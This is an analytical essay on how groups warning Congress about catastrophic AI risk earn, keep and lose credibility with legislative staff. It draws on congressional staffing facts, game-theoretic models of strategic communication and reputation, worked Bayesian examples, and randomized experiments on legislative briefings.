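# How AI Risk Advocates Earn, Lose and Try to Buy Credibility with Legislators and Their Staff

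## What credibility means in a legislative office, and who decides whom to believe

The United States Congress passes laws on far more subjects than its members can study, so members and their aides depend for much of what they know on outsiders such as companies, trade associations, universities, charities and campaign groups. A source has credibility with a legislative office when the people there believe that what it tells them is accurate and complete. Groups that want laws against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) probably need credibility more than most lobbies do. A farm lobby can point to last year's drought, but these groups mostly warn of events that have not happened, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or humans losing control of very capable systems, and an aide with twenty minutes has few ways to check their claims.

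Lobbyists often say that this kind of trust takes years to build, that elections and staff departures erode it, and that money cannot quickly replace it. Testing that claim requires knowing whose trust is at issue, and in Congress it is usually an aide's, at least at first.

### Inside a member's office

Each of the 435 representatives and 100 senators runs a personal office and hires its staffers, the paid aides who do most of the reading, meeting and drafting. Offices and job titles vary a lot. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* drew on members' advertisements for 43 different job titles. According to Akash and hath in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, the usual order of rank on policy is chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, then interns and fellows, though an intern can have a lot of influence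 if the member trusts that intern on a particular subject.

The chief of staff controls the budget and hiring. The legislative director sets the office's legislative priorities, reviews everything the legislative staff write and oversees recommendations on votes. Legislative assistants each cover a set of subjects. According to the Senate Employment Office's *Position Descriptions*, they meet outside groups on the senator's behalf, write the memos that prepare the senator for hearings, draft bills and amendments, and recommend which bills to co-sponsor. Offices typically want legislative assistants to have three to five years of policy experience. Legislative correspondents mostly answer constituents' mail.

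If a warning about AI reaches a senator at all, it tends to arrive as a few lines in a memo that a legislative assistant wrote and a legislative director reviewed. Either of them can cut it, so to be credible with an office, an advocate usually has to be credible with at least two unelected staff members.

### Committees, and who handles AI

Most detailed work on bills happens in committees, panels of members that each cover a set of subjects. A member of the majority party chairs every committee, and the senior member from the other party, the ranking member, leads the minority side. The chair largely controls the agenda. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a committee receives far more bills than it could examine, and the chair picks which ones get a hearing, where invited witnesses testify, or a markup,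 where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

Committees have their own staffers, with titles such as counsel or professional staff member. They find witnesses, draft members' questions, write bills and amendments, and deal with outside groups, so they often decide in practice which experts a committee hears. On policy, each staffer answers to either the chair or the ranking member, not to the committee as a whole.

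House committee staff fell from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023, according to Lenhart (2026) in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*. Most of the fall came in 1995, when a new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich carried out a campaign promise to cut committee staff by a third.

Hardly anyone in a member's personal office works only on AI. In October 2026, Irwin (*Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, 2026) could find no House member who directly employed such a person. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire a fellow who appeared to be the first, starting with the new Congress in January 2027. In other offices, the aide who takes the AI meetings also covers several other subjects. Personal staff get most of their technical knowledge from committee staff, whose briefings they adapt to their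 member's priorities.

Which committee matters depends on the bill. The May 2026 update of *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), a guide for staffers from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists fifteen committees with some jurisdiction over AI, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. Senate Commerce oversees the federal standards agency that works on AI testing. Senate Banking handles export controls, so it has a say over sales of AI chips to China. The two Armed Services committees handle military uses. A group may spend three years winning over one committee's staff and then find that the bill it cares about has gone to another committee.

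Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical subjects, and closed it in 1995 after it had produced about 750 reports. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, has since built a technology team of more than 100 people. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, one scholar of Congress describes that team as better than nothing. Outside programmes also provide some expertise. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces 15 technologists placed in offices and committees for 2026. Company briefings fill much of the remaining gap. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

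Samuel Hammond, an AI policy director at a Washington think tank, told Transformer that staffers keep arriving with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Staffers in that position can rarely judge a technical claim on its merits, so the practical alternative is to judge the person making it.

### The two-year clock

A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end of it expires (Library of Congress, 2020). The present Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. A member can introduce the same text again in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts over, perhaps before a new committee chair with new staff.

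Most bills never become law. Members introduced 5,069 bills between January and August 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), and 34 public laws were enacted in the same period. Those figures don't give an exact success rate, because some of the laws began as bills in 2025, but they show the scale. Legis1 counts 274 laws in the whole previous Congress. A bill can fail at many points. The chair may ignore it, House leaders may never schedule it, and in the Senate it usually takes three-fifths of the chamber to end debate and force a vote. Both chambers then have to agree on identical text before the bill goes to the president.

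So members with a small bill try to attach it to a large one, ideally one that Congress feels it must pass. These include government funding bills and the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and has passed every year for more than half a century. In September 2026, Gold (2026) reported on one such attempt in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In early December, three bills restricting AI chip exports were headed for the same package. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and only Tim Scott, who chairs Senate Banking, still had to approve. At that stage, being trusted by Scott's office matters much more than being trusted by four hundred others.

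Elections change who holds these positions. When Democrats take over the House majority in January 2027, they will chair every House committee and hire most committee staff. Outside groups know this, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) describes one coalition, Chamber of Progress, making its pitch to the incoming Congress two days after the November election.

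### Credibility, access, influence and standing

People in Washington use "influence" loosely, for anything from a returned phone call to a rewritten bill. Four terms keep these things apart.

Credibility here means the belief that a source is accurate and complete. A lobbyist who says only true things still lets an aide down by leaving out a fact that the other side will raise at the hearing.

Access is the ability to get a meeting or a reply from an office, whether or not anyone there believes what they hear. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that a dozen congressional aides, some from offices central to AI legislation, flew to Austin at industry expense to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Those companies were lobbying for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state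 laws on the same subject. The trip is good evidence that the companies had access, but it doesn't show whether the aides were persuaded.

Influence is a change that a source causes in what an office does, such as a bill edit, a hearing question or a vote. Causation is hard to establish because a senator who votes as a group asked may have already planned to vote that way.

Standing means having both credibility and access. A group or person has it with particular offices, not with Congress as a whole.

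Suppose a group briefs forty offices in one spring. Aides answer its emails, consider its two analysts honest and careful, and pass its memo around. By the end of the year, no member has introduced a bill, asked a question or changed a vote because of it. The group has access and credibility, and therefore standing, but no influence. This may not be the group's fault. The forty members may sit on the wrong committees, or party leaders may not want the issue on the floor. Influence without credibility is also possible. An office may accept a paragraph from a lobbyist whom nobody there trusts, because an important employer back home wants it.

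The example is invented but plausible. Akash, who held some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in mid-2023, often met aides who seemed sincerely worried about human extinction from AI but had no plans to do anything about it.

### The claim, in four parts

"Credibility is a slowly accumulated asset" combines more than one claim, and a person could accept some and reject the rest. The claims are easier to test separately.

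1. Standing builds with repeated accurate dealings. An office that has found a group right several times believes it more readily the next time. It would count against this if offices trusted newcomers as much as groups with a long clean record, if groups whose statements turned out wrong lost nothing by it, or if trust simply followed party and ideology.
2. Standing helps when Congress acts. When a chance to legislate comes, offices turn to the sources they already trust, and the law looks different as a result. Cases in which members under deadline took their text from whichever side had the most political weight, while long-trusted advisers did no better than strangers, would count against it.
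3. Standing is lost when people leave. If a group's calls still get answered, and its word still carries weight, after the aide who knew it has gone, then the trust belonged to something more durable than a personal relationship. There is an awkward middle case, where the aide moves to another office and goes on trusting the group there. Then the standing has moved, and the group may even have gained.
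4. Money cannot buy standing quickly. The evidence against this would be a new, well-funded organization that offices believed, within a year or two, as readily as they believed established ones. It might get there by hiring former staffers, or by recruiting endorsers, meaning people whom an office already trusts and who vouch for someone else. A full calendar of meetings would not be enough, because nobody doubts that money buys access.

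These four parts are also in tension. If trust builds slowly and staffers leave quickly, no group gets far ahead, and a rich newcomer has little to catch up on. All four can be true only if established groups gain trust faster than they lose it when staffers leave.

### The advocates and their tax status

AI risk advocates are the groups and experts who press legislators to act on catastrophic or existential risks from AI. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The advocates include research and campaigning charities such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, individual scientists, and volunteer movements. PauseAI's *US lobby guide* advises volunteers to look up a legislator's committee seats and past remarks on AI before asking for a meeting.

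What such a group may do depends partly on the section of the tax code that covers it. A 501(c)(3) organization is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. The IRS, the federal tax agency, judges "substantial" case by case, and a charity that goes too far can lose its exemption. Many charities can choose a spending limit instead. Under the scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that spends $800,000 a year on its mission may spend up to $145,000 of that on lobbying (20% of the first $500,000, then 15% of the next $300,000). The limit never exceeds $1 million, however large the charity. Private foundations, which fund many of these groups, pay a tax on any lobbying spending of their own, under the Treasury regulation on FindLaw.

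A 501(c)(4) organization, or social welfare group, can lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main activity. Its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Some advocates run a 501(c)(4) alongside a 501(c)(3) charity.

The limits on charities are looser than they seem. The Rose Foundation's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2021) explains that lobbying generally means communication intended to influence specific legislation. A charity can spend all year teaching aides how developers test AI models without using its lobbying allowance, but asking them to co-sponsor a particular bill counts against it. So either kind of group can do most of the patient work that is supposed to build credibility. Neither kind generally has to reveal its donors to the public, so an aide who wants to know who paid for a briefing may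 have to ask.

### What evidence there is

Political scientists have built formal models of when a lobbyist gains by telling the truth. Researchers have run experiments on legislators and their staff and surveyed them about whom they rely on. Disclosure filings show what clients pay revolving-door lobbyists (former legislators or staffers), and payroll records show how long aides stay. Some advocates have published accounts of their own meetings. Hearing transcripts record witnesses' predictions, which can be compared with what happened. Histories of individual bills sometimes show whose advice went into the text.

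Almost none of this measures credibility directly. A reply to an email shows access, and a changed clause shows influence if the cause is clear. When a lobbyist's income falls after a friendly senator retires, the filings don't show whether clients were paying for the senator's trust or only for access. Asking staffers has problems too, because they are supposed to be kind to visitors, as Akash and hath note, and will not tell one that the meeting was a waste of time. Akash put more weight on what staffers did afterwards, such as introducing a colleague or sending over a draft their office was working on. Those are better signs, though they came from only a minority of the meetings.

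## Theories of why a truthful record should pay, and when it does not

When a visitor tells an aide that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, the aide has an obvious reason to doubt it, because the visitor wants a new law. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk. The sender gives up nothing by sending it and has a stake in what the listener does next, and the listener can't verify it at the time.

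*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much information a sender can convey to a receiver when the two prefer somewhat different actions. The sender knows some fact, and the receiver acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

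Suppose the seriousness of a risk could be anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely, and a group always wants the office to respond as if the risk were 0.1 higher than it is. If the aide believed the group's figures, the group would add 0.1 every time. She would learn to subtract it, the group would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. The group can credibly tell her only whether the risk is above or below 0.3. At exactly 0.3, the group wants a response of 0.4. "Low" would produce a response of 0.15 and "high" one of 0.65, which are equally far from 0.4, so the group has no reason to misreport. If the gap between what the group wants and what the office wants reaches 0.25, the aide learns nothing from anything the group tells her.

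An office that mostly shares a group's aims can learn more from it than a hostile office can, even if both hear the same briefing. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, adds that real senders tend to be more truthful, and real receivers more credulous, than the model's equilibrium predicts, so the model probably understates what an aide learns from a single meeting.

### Building trust and cashing it in

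The aide in that model knows the sender's motives. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modeled a receiver who is unsure of them and deals with the sender repeatedly. The sender may be a friend, who shares the receiver's aims and tells the truth, or an enemy, who has opposing interests. After each decision, the receiver learns whether the report was true.

An enemy who lies at once gains little, because the receiver barely trusts him yet and will ignore him afterwards. So he may begin by telling the truth, which makes him look more like a friend with each accurate report, and then lie when a matter is important enough. Sobel calls this cashing in on a reputation.

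When a group lies depends on how much its reputation is still worth. Suppose a group could gain 10 units by deceiving an office about one large bill, and being believed there is worth 2 units a year to the group. It lies if it expects to deal with the office for only four more years, because honesty is then worth 8 units, but it waits if it expects ten more years, because honesty is then worth 20. By the same arithmetic, an office becomes a more tempting target once its member announces their retirement.

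A clean record is therefore good evidence of honesty but not proof, since a patient enemy would have one too. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the research that followed Sobel as showing that early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which then destroys the trust.

The last step depends on the receiver recognising the lie. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to sources whose own information is noisy. An honest source is then sometimes wrong, so an opportunist can pass off a lie as a mistake and mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. AI forecasting is extremely noisy, which protects honest and dishonest groups equally from losing all their credibility over one bad forecast.

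A group may also doubt an office, and wonder whether it will use a confidential briefing as intended or pass it to a rival lobby. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who is unsure of the decision-maker's motives, and either of them can choose how much is at stake in each round. When the possible conflict of interest is large, they start with small matters and let the stakes grow. Under the paper's formula, with three rounds and a possible bias as wide as the gap between the two possible facts, the stakes grow in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16, so about three-quarters of the total is at stake in the last round. Both sides also do better when they can spread the relationship over more rounds, and a two-year Congress may not offer many.

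### How many accurate claims it takes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how fast a record should build trust. Suppose reliable sources are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 60% of the time, and an aide meeting a new group starts with odds of 1 to 1 that it is reliable.

She then checks one of its claims and finds it accurate. A reliable source is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely as an unreliable one to get a claim right, so she multiplies her odds by 1.5. If the claim had been wrong, she would have multiplied them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because reliable sources make a quarter as many errors.

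| Claims the aide has checked | Odds that the group is reliable | Probability that it is reliable | Chance that its next claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 accurate | 1.5 | 60% | 78% |
| 3 accurate | 3.4 | 77% | 83% |
| 5 accurate | 7.6 | 88% | 87% |
| 5 accurate, 1 wrong | 1.9 | 65% | 80% |
| 9 accurate, 1 wrong | 9.6 | 91% | 87% |

One error cancels the credibility gained from between three and four accurate claims. A reliable source is still wrong about one time in ten, so it will usually need about ten checked claims to reach the credibility that five accurate claims with no errors would have given it. If the aide checks one claim every two months, that takes 20 months, or most of a Congress.

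The numbers are invented, and the speed at which a group gains trust is very sensitive to them. It depends on the ratio between how often reliable and unreliable sources get a claim right. Almost anyone can state a bill's number correctly, so a group that does so a hundred times has shown very little. If reliable sources get a harder kind of claim right 90% of the time and unreliable ones only 30%, one correct claim would triple the odds that a group is reliable, and two would raise a newcomer's probability of being reliable from 50% to 90%. So a young group could in principle gain trust quickly by being right, in public, about something difficult.

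An endorsement can also raise the starting odds. If it moves the aide to 4 to 1 before the first meeting, the newcomer begins at 80%, which would otherwise have taken between three and four checked claims. The endorser is risking a record that took time to build, and presumably wants to be careful about whom to endorse.

### Claims that nobody can check in time

These theories depend on the aide finding out who was right. She usually has no way to check a warning of a rare catastrophe while she is in the job.

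Suppose a group tells her that a certain kind of AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any given year. If the group is reliable, that figure is correct. If it exaggerates, the true figure is 0.2%. She stays in her post for three years. The chance that no disaster happens in that time is 94% if the group is reliable and over 99% if it exaggerates. Three years without a disaster would therefore lower her confidence that the group is reliable only from 50% to about 49%. It would take about 76 such years to count against the group as much as a single checked error in the earlier example. A disaster within the three years would raise her confidence to about 91%, but the warning would have failed to prevent it.

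If Congress acts on a warning and no disaster follows, an aide can't easily tell whether the law worked or the danger never existed.

Advocates could get round this by also making claims that can be checked soon, such as what a developer's next safety test will find or which committee will take up a bill. Some of the warnings they have given Congress are specific enough to check. This should help somewhat, because a group that keeps getting near-term facts right is probably careful, and careful people are more likely to be right about distant ones. But the inference is weakest where advocates need it most, since someone can be excellent at reading test results and still have poor judgment about extinction. Sobel's enemy would also tell the truth about small things the aide can check, in order to be believed about a large one she can't.

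*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) examines a version of this problem in which receivers see a sender's past messages but never learn what the truth was. Each receiver stays for one round, and the next inherits the record. An aide in that position might see that a group had warned about half of the AI bills it commented on, but she couldn't tell from this whether it had picked the dangerous half or chosen at random.

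They found that, for a broad class of reporting rules, a patient sender can still gain nearly as much as if it could commit to the rule in advance. Misreporting has to hurt the sender at least slightly, and receivers have to think it possible that the sender follows the rule. For a scientist who briefs Congress, the harm might be embarrassment in front of colleagues who know the evidence. The guarantee weakens if receivers think the sender is likely to be the coin-tossing kind. It also assumes that every new receiver can see the old messages, but a new aide may have only an unread folder on the group.

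### Warnings that fit the suspected bias

Accuracy may not help a group even when the aide can check its claims. In the worked example, a correct claim always raised a group's standing because unreliable sources were assumed to make random errors. Aides are more likely to suspect an AI risk group of seeing danger everywhere than of making random errors.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, modelled an adviser who may share the decision-maker's aims or may want one particular decision whatever the evidence. Morris proved that, if the adviser's reports carry any information, giving the advice a biased adviser would favour lowers the adviser's reputation even when the advice turns out to be right.

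Suppose an honest group warns only when its evidence points to danger, and that evidence is right nine times in ten, while a biased group always warns. An aide thinks a group is equally likely to be honest or biased, and that the danger is equally likely to be real or not. When the danger is real, an honest group warns only 90% of the time, so a warning that proves right lowers the odds that the group is honest by a tenth. A false alarm lowers them by nine-tenths. The first warning also raises her estimate of the danger from 50% to 63%, less than it would if she knew the group was honest. If the group instead told her there was no danger, her estimate would fall to 10%, because only an honest group would say so. If she were already 88% sure the group was honest, a warning would raise her estimate to 81%.

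Telling offices when a scare is overblown can make a group's later warnings more believable, and AI risk groups have plenty of opportunities to do it. But in Morris's model, this boost to reputation also gives an honest group a reason to hold back a true warning so that offices will listen to it later. If the group cares enough about its future influence, its advice stops carrying any information. The decision-maker still gains something from watching reputations, since biased advisers moderate their advice and sometimes reveal their bias. Whether that gain outweighs the lost information depends on the model's parameters. Luo and Wolitzky note that a small penalty for lying would restore honest communication in an endlessly repeated version of Morris's game.

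### Access through knowledge of voters

Economists' models mostly assume that legislators want to know the truth about a policy. Hansen (1991), in *Gaining Access*, a history of the farm lobby in Congress, assumed instead that legislators want to win re-election and are often unsure which positions will help. Hansen used hearings, interviews, oral histories, farm journals and newspapers to study when legislators let a group into the circle of people they regularly consult. This kind of access is stronger than a returned phone call and closer to standing.

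Hansen argues that legislators come to rely on a group only if two conditions hold. The group must have a competitive advantage, meaning it helps legislators with their voters better than rivals such as party organizations do. Legislators must also expect the issue to recur. Getting to know a group takes time, and relying on it may mean neglecting an older adviser, so a legislator won't do this for a problem that might be gone by the next election.

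The American Farm Bureau lost its place as the leading farm organization despite its long history with Congress. According to a review of Hansen's history in FEE, a free-market foundation's publication, legislators turned to groups that represented producers of particular products, such as dairy farmers. Specialization gave those groups part of their advantage. They also supported existing farm programmes in the 1950s and 1960s, while the Farm Bureau worked against those programmes. The Farm Bureau may have been as accurate as ever and still lost its position because other groups were more useful. That counts against the idea that a group gains standing simply by being honest over time, although Hansen's history doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy from everything else that changed.

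Consumer lobbies fared worse and never got into the farm policy circle. They may be the closer parallel for AI risk groups. Almost everyone eats, and almost everyone would suffer from an AI catastrophe, but a legislator needs to hear that some voters will choose candidates based on the issue. On Hansen's theory, a technically perfect briefing does little to show this. A series of elections in which AI clearly changed votes would help much more, provided that the advocates understood those voters better than the parties did.

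### Lobbying as free help

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if they are trying to persuade legislators or buy their votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite an estimate that farm groups gave an extra $180 in campaign donations per vote during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, and remark that legislators at that price were practically giving their votes away.

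"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbying is a subsidy of free research, drafting and political intelligence to an office that already shares the lobbyist's aims. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff hours for all of them, so work on AI means less work on something else. A lobbyist's help lets the legislator's staff do more in those hours without changing her goals.

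How much a group's help adds to an office's work on AI depends on how much time the office already gives the issue. Suppose a group does ten hours of work that an office would otherwise have done itself. An office that gives a tenth of its time to AI will put about one of the freed hours into AI, while an office that gives half its time to AI will put in five. So lobbyists should concentrate on their strongest allies. They can also keep freed time from going to other issues by offering help that is only useful if the office adds work of its own, such as an idea for an amendment that a legislative assistant then has to draft and persuade colleagues to support. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is of this kind, and compare it to a matching grant. The same hours also achieve more with a committee chair, who has expert staff and controls the agenda.

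Under this theory, a group that wants the same thing as an office has no motive to mislead it, so the office can rely on the group after a shorter record of honesty. The theory also explains why think tanks and public interest groups with no voters to mobilise and no money for campaigns still get plenty of meetings. Aides call them because they are useful. Hall and Deardorff write that "lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill", but they expect serious attempts at deception to be uncommon, since a group's testimony and press releases usually make its aims plain.

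AI risk advocates face two difficulties. First, a subsidy needs an ally to receive it, and the aides whom Akash met in 2023, who were worried about AI but had no plans to act, would probably have spent most of the time it freed on other things. Second, allies can disagree about means. A member may want a modest bill that can pass this year, while the group wants a strong one. Hall and Deardorff concede that the temptation to mislead returns as these differences grow. If the bill's prospects fade, the group may want to work harder on it just as the member moves on to something more promising.

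On this account, lobbyists still try to persuade a legislator when the legislator has only weak views, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. Such occasions are uncommon, but they may decide whether a major AI bill passes. A group that has spent years helping its allies could reach them with no track record among undecided legislators.

### Lobbyists who turn clients away

A lobbyist can also earn trust by turning some clients away. *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, by Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, models a client who wants a favour and a busy politician who doesn't know whether granting it would serve her own interests. She can spend effort investigating, or rely on the lobbyist who brought the request. If he brings every client who pays, she can't use his backing to judge a request. She then stops giving his clients special treatment, and they no longer have a reason to pay him.

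A lobbyist who cares only about fees finds it hard to turn away weak requests. One who shares the politician's outlook, or is personally attached to her, turns away more of them because he loses something when she makes a bad decision. Hirsch and colleagues tested this using reports from the two Congresses between 2007 and 2010, in which lobbyists for foreign clients must list their individual contacts. Lobbyists were more likely to have contacted politicians close to them in ideology, and fees were higher for such contacts. But among lobbyists and politicians who were in touch at all, lobbyists closer to the politician in ideology brought her fewer clients. If they were simply selling access to friends, we would expect them to bring more.

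The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it. A lobbyist might bring a senator few clients because few of them needed that senator, and foreign governments are unusual clients. A cause group represents only itself, so it has no clients to choose among, but it can still be selective about its requests. An aide has much more reason to take notice when a group that usually asks for nothing calls about one clause than when the group has declared each of the last twelve AI bills essential.

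### Where the predictions conflict

The theories have different implications for how quickly a group gains standing, whether a newcomer can catch up, and whether one group can have standing with both parties.

| Account | Speed | Newcomers | Both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | Slow to build and quick to lose, depending on how often offices can check claims | Start behind, unless an endorser improves their starting odds | Possible, if both sides can check the same record |
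| Hansen | Little movement for years, then rapid change when elections show what voters want | Stay outside until they understand voters better than existing advisers do | Possible wherever members of both parties need the same voters |
| Hall and Deardorff | Fast once aims match and the help is good | Welcome if they bring useful work | Only through separate allies in each party |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Fast for people who already share the politician's outlook | Can hire a trusted lobbyist, if the request has merit | Usually takes a different lobbyist for each side |

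Hansen's theory and Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory differ most in their predictions about newcomers. Hall and Deardorff would expect a new AI group with no members in any district to become a regular source for several offices within a year if it drafts well and the offices already care about AI. On Hansen's theory this should be rare, because the group can't tell the offices much about voters. Repeated requests for drafts would be better evidence that a group had become a regular source than a count of its meetings.

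Showing a political leaning can also gain a group trust in one party and lose it in the other. Hall and Deardorff suggest that even a small campaign donation may help a lobbyist by confirming to a legislator that they are on the same side. An office in the other party can read the same donation as a sign of bias and discount the group's advice. As in Morris's model, it would discount even true warnings. A group that wants deep trust from a few committed allies might therefore make its leanings clear early. A group that hopes to be believed by both parties would have reason to stay out of campaigns, though it would probably get less done for a while.

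Sobel's theory and the subsidy theory are easier to reconcile. A record of accuracy matters most when an office doubts a group's motives, and Hall and Deardorff mainly describe offices that have no such doubts. If both theories are right, a group could work well with friendly offices for years and learn very little about how far its opponents trust it.

The theories also differ on what a group's standing depends on, and so on whether it survives an aide's departure. In Sobel's model it depends on what a particular receiver has seen, so when an aide leaves, the group has to start again with her successor unless she passes the record on. In Hansen's account it depends on the group's usefulness with voters, who remain after the aide leaves. In Hall and Deardorff's, it should survive if the new aide works for the same member with the same priorities. A personal tie of the kind Hirsch and colleagues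 describe would move with the politician or staffer.

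## Experiments and surveys on how legislators and staff use outside information

If legislators act on a sound briefing from someone they have never dealt with, a long record of accuracy matters less than lobbyists tend to think. Political scientists have tried to test whether legislators do this by getting lobbyists, caucuses and university researchers to choose at random whom they brief. Any later difference between legislators who got a briefing and those who didn't is then due to the briefing or to chance. Other researchers have asked staffers whom they trust, and the answers don't match the experimental results very well.

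### A briefing from inside the legislature

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) reports on briefing 76 legislators in a Southern US state while working as an intern for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in the subject. Legislators had few people to ask about veterans' bills because none of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans and the legislature had closed its joint committee on veterans' affairs.

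The experiment covered 16 bills, and each legislator got a briefing on four chosen at random. In one-to-one meetings over three weeks, Zelizer explained the problem behind each bill, how it would change the law and what it would cost, and made clear that the caucus had not endorsed it. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills in their briefings and 8.1% of the others. The difference of 5.4 percentage points (standard error 2.2) amounts to about one extra co-sponsor for every 19 times Zelizer briefed a legislator on a bill.

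One bill contained a serious drafting error, so its briefings were negative. Legislators who got one were 16 points less likely to co-sponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had fixed the error by the time of the vote. Zelizer singled out this one bill afterwards, and the drop in co-sponsorship could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that legislators responded to what the briefings said and weren't just being kind to the intern who gave them.

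The briefings mostly influenced legislators who already tended to co-sponsor the same colleague's other bills. A briefing roughly doubled co-sponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%, among legislators who had co-sponsored that colleague's bills at an average rate, but made little difference among those who had rarely done so. Crawford and Sobel's model and the subsidy theory both predict this pattern. In a separate experiment, however, the effect was largest across party lines. A caucus of first-term members from both parties discussed randomly selected bills at its meetings, and the discussions raised co-sponsorship most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's.

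Information from briefings also reached legislators who had not been briefed on a bill themselves but shared an office with a colleague who had. Using data from the first experiment and a repeat the next year, Zelizer estimated that having such an officemate was nearly 80% as effective as a direct briefing. The effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, presumably because members don't bother to ask about a bill they will never have to vote on.

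An intern has no long record with legislators, so these legislators probably believed the intern because they trusted the caucus. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a newcomer can be believed within weeks when a trusted group sends them, at least on a subject with little opposition. Losing a trusted group may matter more. After the veterans' committee closed, average co-sponsorship of veterans' bills in the state House fell by 6.9 points, with no similar fall for other bills. The closure wasn't random, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment, but the change was at least as large as the one the briefings produced.

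### The same facts from an advocate

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether the messenger mattered. In 2016 they returned to the same legislature with 16 veterans' bills and randomly assigned 81 members to hear from the caucus staffer, a citizen advocate or neither. Both messengers gave the same information in face-to-face meetings. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who went to caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

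After adjusting for differences between bills, Camp and colleagues found that neither the staffer's effect on co-sponsorship (4.0 percentage points, standard error 3.1) nor the advocate's (−1.2 points, standard error 2.1) was distinguishable from zero. Before adjustment, legislators had co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer briefed them on, compared with 13.5% of the advocate's and 16.3% of those in the comparison group. The staffer's figure was higher partly because the staffer happened to present a disproportionate share of the briefings on two popular bills.

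Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staffers may have a credibility advantage over outside advocates. The adjusted figures support this only weakly, because the gap of about five points between the two messengers could be due to chance. The result for the advocate alone is firmer. The 95% confidence interval for his effect runs from about −5 to +3 points, so he very probably had a smaller effect than the caucus intern had the year before.

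The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. In 2016 and again in 2017, the in-house lobbyist for a private college asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the state budget. Each legislator also got a research sheet on one of the items, selected at random. The sheets didn't increase support. In 2016, legislators tweeted support for 1.4% of the items they had research on and 2.9% of the others, and in 2017 for 2.4% and 3.4%. In 2018, the president of a college trade association emailed roughly half of 196 legislators about student aid, and no legislator in either group tweeted.

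All three lobbyists already had strong relationships in their legislatures, so these were not cold contacts. But the legislators in the comparison groups knew the same lobbyists, so any support the lobbyists had earned through years of good work would appear in both groups and cancel out in the comparison. Camp and colleagues therefore measured the effect of one more briefing on legislators who already knew the source.

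The experiments also left out some of the most important offices. The college lobbyist would not leave contact with certain party leaders to chance, so those leaders were not in the experiment, and the 2018 test excluded legislators with leadership or key committee posts. A lobbyist with standing would presumably use it on those people. The bills were also largely finished by the time of the experiments, and free help with drafting, the kind of help Hall and Deardorff think matters most, comes earlier. One legislator wrote back to the lobbyist to say he was on board and was talking to the higher education chair. Counting tweets would not capture that conversation, which may well have been the most useful result of the experiment.

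The two college experiments shared 180 legislators, so Camp and colleagues could also look at repeated contact. Support was 2.4% where a legislator had received research on an item in neither year, 3.2% where they had received it in one year, and 1.2% where they had received it in both. The last group had only 85 observations, so 1.2% is a single tweet, which is too little to draw any conclusion about repeated contact. Two rounds of email also bear little resemblance to a working relationship.

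### Away from the office

Where a lobbyist talks to someone seems to matter too. In *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), legislators in a state legislature were randomly assigned to be contacted by a lobbying firm socially, in their offices or not at all. Those contacted socially publicly supported the client's policy more often than those in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points and describe the social contact as taking a legislator's staffer to dinner.

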